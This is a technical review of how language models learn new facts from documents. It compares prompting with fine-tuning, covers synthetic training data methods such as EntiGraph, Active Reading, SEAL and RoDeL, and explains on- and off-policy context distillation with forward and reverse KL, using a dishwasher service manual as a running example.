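| Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, prompting beat fine-tuning at every model size. With 150, fine-tuning was clearly ahead because the prompted models gained nothing from the extra examples. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone in every case. With 150 examples, the 2-billion-weight model using both methods did better than the 27-billion-weight model with prompting alone.

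The type of task can matter more than the number of examples. In one task, the model had to say after each of 20 digits whether the total so far was even or odd. The largest Gemma model barely reached 2% accuracy with 300 examples in its prompt, but it got every test case right after fine-tuning on about 100. Fine-tuning made translation into English from languages with little training text slightly worse, however. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model mostly relied on translation skills from pretraining, which a few hundred new examples could damage but not improve.

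Other work confirms that adding examples to a prompt eventually stops helping. In *AdapShot* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512, and it ran out of memory at 1,024. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance beyond about 900 examples. It also reports the strongest result for prompting with little data, in which three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000.

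These models were fairly small, and larger ones use long prompts better. The best evidence here on a much stronger model comes from *OraclePhys* (2026), in which an 8-billion-weight model learned from 4,000 example structures to analyse how buildings respond to loads and damage. It scored 0.30 higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 32 worked examples in its prompt. Opus did no better than a formula of about 30 lines. This shows that 32 examples in the prompt were no substitute for thousands in training, even for a far more capable model, but not that fine-tuning makes better use of each example, since the small model had 125 times as many.

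### Using the weights and the prompt together

Bornschein and colleagues' combination did best, which suggests that examples in the weights and in the prompt contribute different things. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, tested this with made-up words whose meaning the model could learn only from 50 examples. They gave four small models the examples in the prompt, in the weights, or in both. To put the examples in the weights, they trained the models directly on them for 2 or 20 steps, without a teacher.

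All four models recalled every plain fact when the examples were in the prompt, but none recalled more than 5% from the weights. One model still recalled less than 5% after 200 training steps. These results come from quick training on raw text, which the previous section showed to be a poor way of storing facts, and distillation could do better.

One task needed the examples in both the prompt and the weights. The model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them depending on the result, following a rule it could only infer from the examples. After 20 steps of training, the four models scored 88% to 99% with the examples in both places, 26% to 81% with them only in the prompt, and 3% to 46% with them only in the weights. In the smallest Qwen model, units associated with the comparison were more active when the examples were in the prompt, and units associated with the arithmetic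 were more active when they were in the weights. Both groups were active when the examples were in both places. This fits a division of labour between the prompt and the weights, but the researchers didn't test whether the activity caused the better answers.

Combining them can also do harm. The Llama model that recalled every fact from its prompt before training recalled only 19% after 20 training steps, although the examples were still in the prompt. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples in the prompt later gain little from relevant ones. If the training examples are always close matches for the question, the models tend to copy their answers and do worse on questions without a close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training avoided both problems.

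*UniMem* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval for rare tasks and training for common ones. It stores examples of unfamiliar tasks and retrieves them into the prompt when a similar question arrives. Once it has enough similar examples, it trains a small block of memory on them and uses that block for later questions of the same kind. This raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 4.0 points across three models. With this method, the dishwasher company would train on the repair codes that come up every day and retrieve past reports for the ones that come up twice a year.

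## Turning a document into training material

The dishwasher company has a manual but no collection of technicians' questions about it, and the student learns only what the training questions cover. So developers usually have a language model write the training material from the document.

### Why repeating the text teaches little

The simplest approach is to train the model repeatedly on the document itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) tried this with short passages from SQuAD. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a passage it had not seen, and 33.5% after training on it. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. The model did worse on questions about these texts after training than before.

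Yang and colleagues argue that a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements to learn one fact. Their example is linear algebra, which a model knows because its pretraining text included textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and program code that treat the same ideas in different ways. The manual gives the filter's life once, and training on page 40 a thousand times adds no variety. It also does little to help the model answer the reverse question of which part lasts 400 hours. Yang and colleagues also suspect that so much training on a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general command of English.

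### From one page to several kinds of training text

Suppose the company's machine is called the H50, and page 40 reads: "Replace the inlet filter after 400 hours. Close the water valve first." Page 112 adds that hard water halves all service intervals. A language model could turn this into the following:

| Kind | Training text | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | An inlet filter on the H50 dishwasher lasts 400 operating hours. Shut the water valve before taking it out. | None, as the model learns the text itself |
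| Factual question | After how many hours does an H50 dishwasher need a new inlet filter? | 400 hours |
| Question linking two passages | A restaurant in a hard-water town has an H50 dishwasher. How often does the inlet filter need replacing? | Every 200 hours, because hard water halves the usual 400 |
| Bad question | According to the text above, what should be closed first? | The water valve |

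The last question is clear only with page 40, which is in the teacher's prompt but not the student's. The student can therefore learn only to answer "the water valve" whenever someone asks what to close first, even if the question is about a gas oven. If the company trains one model on several manuals, the same question may also appear in the training data with different answers.

The company would first split the manual into passages so that the questions cover every page. But a passage from page 40 may not mention the H50. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) puts the title of the source passage above every generated statement, and the company could do the same with the machine's name.

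A model then reads each passage and writes questions that make sense without it. Published test questions often don't, because their writers assumed that the reader had the text. Yang and colleagues had to add the article's title and author to all 4,609 of their test questions, many of which asked, for example, what "the author" thinks. Splitting the document also makes questions that connect different passages rare, because the model sees only one passage at a time.

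Next, the teacher answers the questions with the manual in its prompt, and a filter, usually another language model with a list of rules, removes the bad questions. *PIXELRAG* (2026), a paper on searching screenshots of web pages, rejects questions that mention a table the reader can't see. It also rejects questions such as who captained HMS Defence, a ship that had many captains over the centuries. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) adds a borderline class between self-contained and context-dependent questions, which includes questions with a clear subject but many valid answers. The answers need checking too, and *RoDeL* discards any that are empty or unfinished.

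*Data Quality over Capacity* (Figuerola Hurtado, 2026) describes a full version of this process. A language model extracts claims from each passage and attaches a word-for-word source quote to each, which makes invented claims easy to detect. It then writes eight differently worded training questions per claim and two more for testing. The model being trained first learns to predict the passages and their paraphrases, then learns to answer the questions. In this second stage, only the answer tokens count towards the loss.

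### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues developed EntiGraph, a systematic way of linking passages. A language model first lists the important people, places, names and concepts in a document. The software then picks two or three of them, and the model rereads the document and writes a text about how they are related. For the manual, a text about "inlet filter" and "hard water" would have to combine information from pages 40 and 112. A list of 100 entries yields 4,950 pairs, so the model can write many texts before it has to repeat itself.

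GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million tokens of articles and books into 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 for every original one. At that rate, the dishwasher manual would become 17.5 million tokens. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight Llama model on this material twice, mixing in general web text. They then tested it on QuALITY, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, without the articles in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model reached 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages in its prompt, so training achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval.

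Accuracy with EntiGraph grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training material, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly rephrase the articles using three prompts, for easy, medium and hard versions. They stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was clearly lower and rising more slowly than with EntiGraph.

They explain the shape of the curve with a simplified model of learning. A document directly links some pairs of things, and a language model trained on the raw text knows only those links. Each round of EntiGraph picks two things at random. If a chain of links leads from the first to the second, the model learns how the first relates to everything along the chain. If there is no chain, it learns nothing. After t rounds, the share of all pairs that the model knows is about

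p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of pairs that the document links directly, and C is the further share that a reader could work out from it. The sum runs over groups of pairs, where a_k is the chance that one round supplies a given pair in group k, and μ(k) is the fraction of pairs in that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and the share approaches p + C. It can't go higher, because rewriting can't add facts that the document doesn't imply. Pairs that lie on many chains come up early and the rest take much longer, so the share grows fast at first, then logarithmically for a long stretch, and finally levels off. The formula closely fitted the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, where no plateau was yet visible.

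The 2024 experiment left open whether the gain came from GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge, since that model could answer 51.3% of the questions without the articles. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), reports a test in which a much weaker model, an 8-billion-weight Llama, wrote the training text. Accuracy was lower at every amount of material but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo's 51.3%. The method also worked on 15 lecture transcripts totalling 124,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the manual, though the gain was smaller, from 48.3% to 53.9%.

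The thesis also includes a check of 150 sentences from the generated text. About half were interpretation or opinion, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest. That is a good rate for questions about stories and journalism. For text generated from a service manual, the same rate would leave about one factual sentence in 18 unsupported, so the company would need a check like Figuerola Hurtado's quotes.

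### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model is given a document and proposes several strategies for learning it, such as making a timeline of a historical period, writing quiz questions or explaining the content by analogy. It then applies each strategy separately, and the outputs become training text. In a second version, the prompt also names the kind of test the model will be given, and the model first generates questions that might appear on it.

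The researchers compared this with simpler methods, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights and about four billion generated words per method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and to questions about information in company filings.

| Training material | Wikipedia articles | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
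| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, test not named | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, test named | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| No training, document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Active Reading did as well on the Wikipedia questions as the untrained model did with the right article in its prompt, but it remained well behind on the company filings. Adding more paraphrases or generated questions eventually stopped helping, while Active Reading was still improving at four billion words.

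Lin and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that Active Reading covered more of the tested facts. They checked 100 test questions and found that most could be answered from any method's material once there was enough of it. Generated questions and answers covered the most facts but produced a less accurate model than Active Reading did. The second explanation was variety, in which the methods differed more. Texts that Active Reading produced from the same document shared fewer phrases with one another than paraphrases or generated questions did. This fits the EntiGraph results, although neither comparison varied diversity on its own.

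Using material from a larger model didn't improve results. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3% after training on its own material and 62.3% after training on material from a 70-billion-weight model. The larger model also scored higher with its own material than with the smaller model's, 77.1% against 71.5%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model learns best from text close to its existing knowledge.

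When the researchers added four or sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in as much ordinary pretraining text as generated text restored it, though they don't know why the ordinary text helped. They then used this recipe to train an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion generated tokens covering six million Wikipedia articles. The model correctly answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, the wider test from which the Wikipedia questions came, up from 7.3% before this training. A Llama model with 405 billion weights answered 17.1%.

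### Better data or a larger adapter

A developer with poor results could improve the training questions and answers or train a larger adapter. Figuerola Hurtado compared these options in about 100 training runs on collections of up to 99 documents, using a small Gemma 4 model. With 15 documents, questions and answers from a paid model gave 78.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when he replaced them with material from his own pipeline. Doubling the adapter's rank from 32 to 64 added only 3 points. He then had the answers shortened to six words or fewer and removed duplicates and trivia, and accuracy rose to 85.7%.

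The validation loss, measured on examples kept out of training, also suggested that the data was the cause. It never fell below 0.287 with the pipeline's uncleaned material but reached 0.056 with the cleaned-up material. Long answers contain many words that could easily have been different, such as "it should be replaced after" instead of "replace it every", and part of the training goes into reproducing them. Adding EntiGraph-style texts to the cleaned-up questions made no difference beyond the normal variation between runs.

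Better data helped only once the adapter was large enough. At rank 64, the share of known facts that the model recalled fell from 71% with 25 documents to 50% with 50. Doubling the rank to 128 raised it to 64%. With 99 documents, doubling the rank again to 256 at first made recall worse, but halving the learning rate brought it to 61.6%. Rewriting the long answers in the older half of the collection then raised recall to 68.4%.

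The size of the 28-point gain is less certain than its direction. Figuerola Hurtado ran each set-up only once, and his scoring accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, which favours short answers. When he rescored 3,792 answers by exact match, the advantage of short reference answers grew. But cleaning up the data probably also made the test easier, because the number of test questions ranged from 1,772 to 3,990 between runs and the removed trivia would have been among the hardest. The company should also be careful about what it counts as trivia, since a part number resembles a random string but may be what a technician needs.

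### Learning to write study material

All these methods rely on someone's guess about what makes good study material. Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn this from results. Their method, SEAL, repeats the following loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a set of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit.
2. The software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and the passage, using a LoRA adapter.
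3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes the reward.
4. After several self-edits per passage, the software trains the original model on the best ones, so that it writes more like them in future.

After two rounds with 50 passages each, the writer produced longer and more detailed lists of separate facts. The loop is slow because each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. Testing five self-edits for each of 50 passages one at a time would take two to three hours. The loop also needs passages that come with questions and correct answers.

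PaST, from Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, trains the model to use what it has studied and leaves the study material alone. The researchers first fine-tune a model on some documents, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions about them from memory. They subtract the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it and call the difference a skill vector:

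v = θ_rl − θ_sft

Teaching the model a new document takes ordinary fine-tuning on that document and then adding v to the weights, without repeating the reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of SQuAD questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly without the passages in its prompt, after learning them one at a time or many together.

| Training material | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
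|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| PaST | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

With one passage, SEAL made the small model's material as good as GPT-4.1's, and PaST did ten points better than either using the model's ordinary statements. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to use new knowledge may limit it more than the quality of its study material does. But with larger sets of passages, ordinary training on GPT-4.1's statements did as well as PaST, which weakens this claim. Zweiger and colleagues also report another set of figures for 200 passages, with SEAL at 43.8% and GPT-4.1's material at 39.4%, so it isn't clear which works better at that size.

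On ten long documents, PaST reached 44.6% accuracy when the skill vector was added after fine-tuning and 36.5% when it was added before. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 32.9%. Running reinforcement learning on each new document for 100 steps reached 46.2%, but took 91 minutes per document on eight chips.

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to train one model on a series of passages, each with its own self-edit, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL's reward does not penalise forgetting, because each self-edit is tested only on its own passage.

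SEAL also relies on a person to set the basic format of the study material, through an instruction to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) let an 8-billion-weight Qwen model write its own instructions and learn from the results. The best version reached 45.1% on SQuAD, compared with 50.3% for a human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. The model soon settled on very similar instructions. Active Reading avoids this problem by using many strategies side by side instead of selecting the best one. Rewriting levels off in larger experiments, but it makes sense that it did well here, with a short passage and only a few generated texts.

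### Training the writer and the reader separately

In SEAL, the model uses the same weights to write the study material and answer the questions, while PaST trains only the answering. *RoDeL*, published in November 2026, gives each job its own LoRA adapter on a frozen base model. The model uses a teacher adapter to answer practice questions with the document in its prompt. RoDeL distils these answers into a third adapter, which holds the document's content, and the model uses a student adapter to answer new questions from that content.

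For each training document, the teacher writes four sets of answers, and each set is used to train a separate document adapter. The student then answers a test question with each adapter. The set that leads to the best answer receives the highest reward, and reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write similar sets. The student is also rewarded for its own answers. One version trains the teacher's and student's adapters in turn, and the other trains them at the same time.

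The experiment used 270 documents, with one test question each, and a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights. The scores in the table measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Familiar documents came from the two collections used in training, and unfamiliar ones from eight others, including research papers, film scripts and long conversations.

| Method | Familiar kinds of document | Unfamiliar kinds |
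|---|---|---|
| Neither role trained | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| SEAL-style, one adapter for both roles | 33.2 | 44.3 |
| PaST-style, only the student trained | 34.6 | 41.4 |
| RoDeL, roles trained in turn | 38.0 | 47.6 |
| RoDeL, roles trained together | 44.2 | 47.8 |

Training the roles together gained 11.0 points over the SEAL-style method and 9.6 over the PaST-style one on familiar kinds of document, and 3.5 and 6.4 points on unfamiliar kinds. The researchers adapted both of these methods from the originals themselves. For each method with trained roles, they reported the best result from any point in training, which makes those scores slightly too high.

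Some of the improvement has little to do with knowledge. The student had to finish its reasoning and answer within 1,024 tokens. An unfinished or empty answer scored −2, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1. When the two roles began training together, the student's average reward was −0.86, so at least 43% of its answers must have been unfinished or empty. By the end the average was +0.40, so the student had learned to finish in time. A developer could also achieve this by allowing longer answers.

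The researchers also tested the trained teacher with an untrained student. On unfamiliar kinds of document, this pair scored 48.0, about the same as when both were trained. On familiar kinds it scored 40.4, compared with 44.2 when both were trained. Better study material therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement on unfamiliar kinds, which doesn't fit Tang and colleagues' view that the ability to use knowledge is the tighter limit. But a teacher trained without a student adapter did clearly worse, so the adapter was still useful during training.

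Training both roles took about 36 hours on eight chips, compared with 66 hours for the SEAL-style method and 2.5 hours for the PaST-style one. After that, a new document needs no correct answers or further reinforcement learning. Writing a document into an adapter took about 35 seconds on average. It took 10 to 14 minutes for conversations of about 23,500 tokens, half the length of the dishwasher manual, which each came with more than 1,100 practice questions.

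## Choosing whose answers to train on and how to score the mismatch

Once the dishwasher company has its practice questions, it must choose whose answers to train on and how to score the mismatch between teacher and student. In the basic procedure, called off-policy training, the teacher writes the answers. In on-policy training, the student writes each answer without the manual, and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each token in that answer. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a model's way of choosing its next step.

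The other choice is the formula for the mismatch. The basic procedure uses forward KL, and reverse KL swaps the two models:

Σ p_θ(v) · ln( p_θ(v) / p₀(v) )

Reverse KL weights each term by the student's probability, so it penalises the student for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but only slightly for leaving out tokens that are likely. Suppose the teacher would begin half its answers with "Every 400 hours" and half with "After 400 hours". A student that always begins with "Every" has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats at that token. Forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for "After" approaches zero, so it pushes the student to learn both openings.

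The two choices give four combinations:

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the answers | Standard context distillation | Rarely used |
| Student writes the answers | Self-distillation fine-tuning | On-policy context distillation |

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) explains why most developers use only the top-left and bottom-right cells. A forward KL between whole answers breaks down into forward KLs at each token of teacher-written answers, and a reverse KL into reverse KLs at each token of student-written ones. But a developer can use either KL at each token, whoever wrote the answer. Forward KL amounts to fine-tuning on the teacher's full probabilities, while reverse KL amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token equal to the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.

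The researchers tested all four combinations by teaching maths to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, using teachers with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. Reverse KL beat forward KL by an average of 2.5 points, and student-written answers beat teacher-written ones by 1.8. When training covered answers of up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL also made the student's answers longer. In one comparison on school maths problems, they averaged 8,166 tokens, close to the maximum allowed, against 582 with forward KL, while accuracy was only one point higher. A mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy without the extra length.

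Training on student-written answers also takes more compute, because the student has to keep writing new ones as it changes. The teacher's answers and probabilities can be stored once and reused.

The teacher in these tests was just a larger model, whereas in context distillation the teacher's prompt often contains information that the student cannot infer.

### The case for student-written answers

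Off-policy training only teaches the student to continue the teacher's text. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and one odd sentence can put it in a position that didn't occur in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On-policy training covers these positions because the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

Many leading developers now train this way. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen3 as examples. Their teachers are mostly specialised or larger models, and their prompts contain no text hidden from the student. Coding-assistant maker Cursor does something closer to context distillation. It puts a hint about the desired behaviour in the teacher's prompt and trains the same model to behave that way without the hint.

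In February 2026, Ye and colleagues applied the idea to prompts in on-policy context distillation (OPCD), which changes the basic procedure in two places. First, the student answers each question without the text, and a frozen teacher then reads the text, the question and that answer and gives its probabilities at every position. Second, the method scores the mismatch with reverse KL over the student's 256 most likely tokens.

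The researchers ran this for 50 steps of 128 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or games won. In the first three rows, the text is a model's notes on its own earlier attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

| Task | No text, no training | Text in the prompt | Teacher-written, forward KL | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, notes chosen at random | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
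| Frozen Lake, best notes | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, best notes | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical system prompt, Llama 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Safety system prompt, Llama 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt they were meant to replace. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the student practising on training problems that the untrained model never saw. OPCD beat training on teacher-written answers in five of six tests with system prompts. It also stayed within 0.6 points of the untrained model on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly. Training on teacher-written answers lowered the IFEval score by about two points after Frozen Lake.

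The margins between the two methods are small, however. On Frozen Lake, 3.1 points is four games out of 128. The researchers also saved the model every two steps and reported whichever version did best on the test itself, which makes the trained models' scores slightly too high. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) also found reverse KL ahead of forward KL, by one to two points, on two models trained on their own reasoning.

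### What a gain in maths proves

A better maths score doesn't show that the student learned what was in the teacher's prompt. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on its own answers while the teacher saw correct solutions. The model's average score on three competition tests rose by 10.6 points. When they replaced the solutions with a single instruction to cut unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly, the score rose by 17.5 points, although the instruction contained no mathematics. Solutions to other problems also raised the score. They suspect that much of the gain comes from the teacher being more certain of its next token.

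He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, attribute such gains to the length of the student's reasoning. When they used forward KL to train a small model towards a teacher that had seen the solution, the small model's reasoning shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and its score on a set of competition problems fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. When they instead trained models to move away from the teacher, an 8-billion-weight model reasoned at much greater length and its score rose from about 26% to 71.5%, even when the solutions shown to the teacher belonged to other problems.

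These experiments disagree about the mechanism, and both used models with long-reasoning mode switched off, which left much room for improvement. Ye and colleagues had it on for maths, so the same explanation may not account for their 4.7-point gain. Still, the company needs a test that a model can't pass just by changing its reasoning style, such as one on a fact that is new to the model.

### Showing the teacher the answer as well

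Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, the teacher sees the training question and an example answer, and the student writes its own answer from the question alone. Their derivation leads to reverse KL, but forward KL worked best. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) uses the same combination of student-written answers and forward KL, with a worked solution in the teacher's prompt.

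The facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers. When the teacher's prompt included both the article and the answer, the student got 89% of the test questions fully right without the article. When the teacher's prompt included only the article, the student got 75%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers reached 80%, so training on student-written answers did better only when the teacher's prompt also included the answer. The untrained model scored 91% with the right article in its own prompt.

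A company could copy this by paying for a stronger model to write the example answers. Giving the teacher more information doesn't always help, though. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the teacher full worked solutions, only the final answer, or brief hints such as the name of a strategy. The best choice depended on the student's size and the task.

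Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The student also picked up openings such as "Based on the text...", though it had no text, and the researchers suppressed these by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues used a running average of the student's weights as the teacher, because training became unstable when the teacher was an exact copy of the changing student. Ye and colleagues saw the same problem on Sokoban, where the student reached 18.8% with a teacher that kept changing and 53.9% with a frozen one.

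Shenfeld and colleagues compared student-written answers with teacher-written answers from the same teacher only on a tool-calling task, where the student-written answers gave better results. They did not make that comparison for facts.

### Why unfamiliar facts need a different method

In November 2026, Cho and colleagues made the missing comparison with their tables of 64 random codes, which no student can guess. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model for 400 steps with each combination of forward or reverse KL and supplied or student-written answers, varying the alphabet from 2 to 62 symbols and the code length from 2 to 128. Reverse KL did badly with both kinds of answers, and worse with larger alphabets. Forward KL on correct codes supplied in advance stayed almost perfect at every length. Forward KL on student-written answers worked for short codes but collapsed beyond a few dozen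 tokens.

The weakness of reverse KL shows up in its slope. For a token a, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score is

p_θ(a) · [ ln( p_θ(a) / p₀(a) ) − D ]

where D is the whole reverse KL at that position. The student's own probability multiplies everything else, so a token that the student considers very unlikely gets almost no push.

Suppose the right token is "400", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. If both models spread the rest of their probability over the other tokens in the same proportions, the reverse KL divergence D is about 2.29, and ln(0.001/0.9) is about −6.80. The reverse KL slope is then 0.001 × (−6.80 − 2.29), or about −0.009. The forward KL slope for the same probabilities is −0.899, about 100 times as steep.

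The next table repeats the calculation for students that consider every symbol in an alphabet equally likely, ignoring the minus signs.

| Student's probability for the right token | Forward KL push | Reverse KL push | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10 symbols) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.016 (62 symbols) | 0.88 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 99 |

This fits the poor results with wide alphabets. Both formulas are lowest when the student matches the teacher, so they differ in how fast training gets there, which matters because training budgets are limited. OPCD's shortcut makes the problem worse for documents, because the sum leaves out any token that isn't among the student's 256 most likely.

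Student-written answers can also slow learning. Suppose the code is ABCD and the student writes X first. The teacher's probabilities for the next three positions then show how to continue from X, so they don't teach the student that B follows A, that C follows AB or that D follows ABC. If the student considers all 26 letters equally likely, only one in 17,576 of its answers will begin with ABC and give it a chance to learn the D, so it has to learn the A first, then the B, and so on. A teacher-written answer contains ABCD from the start, so the student can learn all four letters in the same step.

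Cho and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of difficulty by comparing codes that were equally hard to guess overall but differed in length. Training on student-written answers with forward KL worked for 23-token codes but failed for 64-token codes. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". When trained on teacher-written answers, the student quickly learned answers of 4 to 32 tokens. When trained on its own answers, it learned the shortest first, and the longest were still behind when training ended.

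On real documents, the formula for scoring the mismatch mattered more than whose answers the model trained on. Cho and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 20 biomedical articles, one at a time, and had it list up to five answers to each test question. A correct answer scored 1 in first place, one half in second, and so on.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers | 0.464 | 0.310 |
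| Student-written answers | 0.450 | 0.324 |

The untrained model scored 0.151 without the article and 0.748 with it. A company that changes only whose answers it trains on and keeps reverse KL would gain nothing here.

### Bringing in the teacher only where needed

The student can write most of an answer about the inlet filter without help. The manual matters at one or two tokens, such as "400". Cho and colleagues built Adaptive-Policy Distillation around this. At each position the software computes κ, the forward KL between teacher and student, and turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

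g = 1 − e^(−κ/τ)

The setting τ controls how large a disagreement must be to open the gate. At τ = 0.3, the value chosen for the Llama model, a disagreement of 0.02 nats gives a gate of about 0.06. In the "400" example, the disagreement κ is about 5.9 nats and the gate is practically 1.

The software draws the next token from a blend of the two models' probabilities, with the gate g as the weight on the teacher's and 1 − g on the student's. It blends the losses with the same weights, g on forward KL and 1 − g on reverse KL. So the student generates "The inlet filter lasts", the teacher in effect supplies "400", and the student continues from the correct number. As the student learns, the two models disagree less and g falls. On one article, g was above one half at 52% of tokens before training and 15% afterwards.

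The next table gives scores on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer. Each model learned one paper at a time.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no document | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| Student-written, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Teacher-written once, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.373 |
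| Teacher-written afresh each step, forward KL | 0.515 | 0.430 |
| Adaptive-Policy Distillation | 0.558 | 0.442 |
| Untrained, document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.701 |

The gated method closed two thirds of the gap to the open document for Llama and about half for Qwen. A few tokens accounted for most of the improvement. With a much less sensitive gate on the biomedical articles, the teacher supplied only 2–3% of the sampling probability, yet the score rose from 0.324 to 0.444, compared with 0.486 for the full method. The gated method scored only 0.043 and 0.012 higher than training on answers the teacher wrote afresh during training, so a developer who finds the gate too much trouble can get most of the benefit from those answers instead.

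GPT-5.4 wrote the test questions for these scores. On the set's 62 human-written questions, the Llama model scored 0.471 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.453 with the gated method and 0.356 with student-written answers and reverse KL. That is too few questions to rank the better methods.

In Hao and colleagues' localised context distillation, the teacher corrects a whole passage of the student's answer. The student compares its answer with feedback, such as a reference solution or the result of running its program, then marks the passage where it went wrong and writes a hint for it. The teacher reads the hint and rewrites only that passage, starting from the student's wording, and the student trains on the rewritten part. If the student wrote "The filter lasts 400 hours. Hard water makes no difference", the teacher would replace the second sentence.

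An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 48.0% on eight maths tests, against 42.4% for OPCD and 31.8% before training. On household tasks in ALFWorld, it succeeded 33.1% of the time, against 24.4% for OPCD and 22.9% before training. Choosing the passage at random gave worse results, as did letting the teacher rewrite everything after the mistake. The method scored highest with both forward and reverse KL.

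This method was tested on skills, and it needs feedback that shows where an answer failed. A service manual can provide that feedback for the practice questions. Adaptive-Policy Distillation doesn't need it, because it finds the important tokens from the probabilities alone, but it must keep the teacher in memory, with the document, while the student writes.

### Behaviour and unfamiliar facts

Hao and colleagues also tested how OPCD's advantage over teacher-written corrections depends on problem difficulty. They grouped maths problems by how often the student solved them in 128 attempts before training, then trained on each group with each method. OPCD did better on problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time, but its advantage disappeared at lower rates. On problems the student had never solved, OPCD barely helped, while teacher-written corrections brought large gains.

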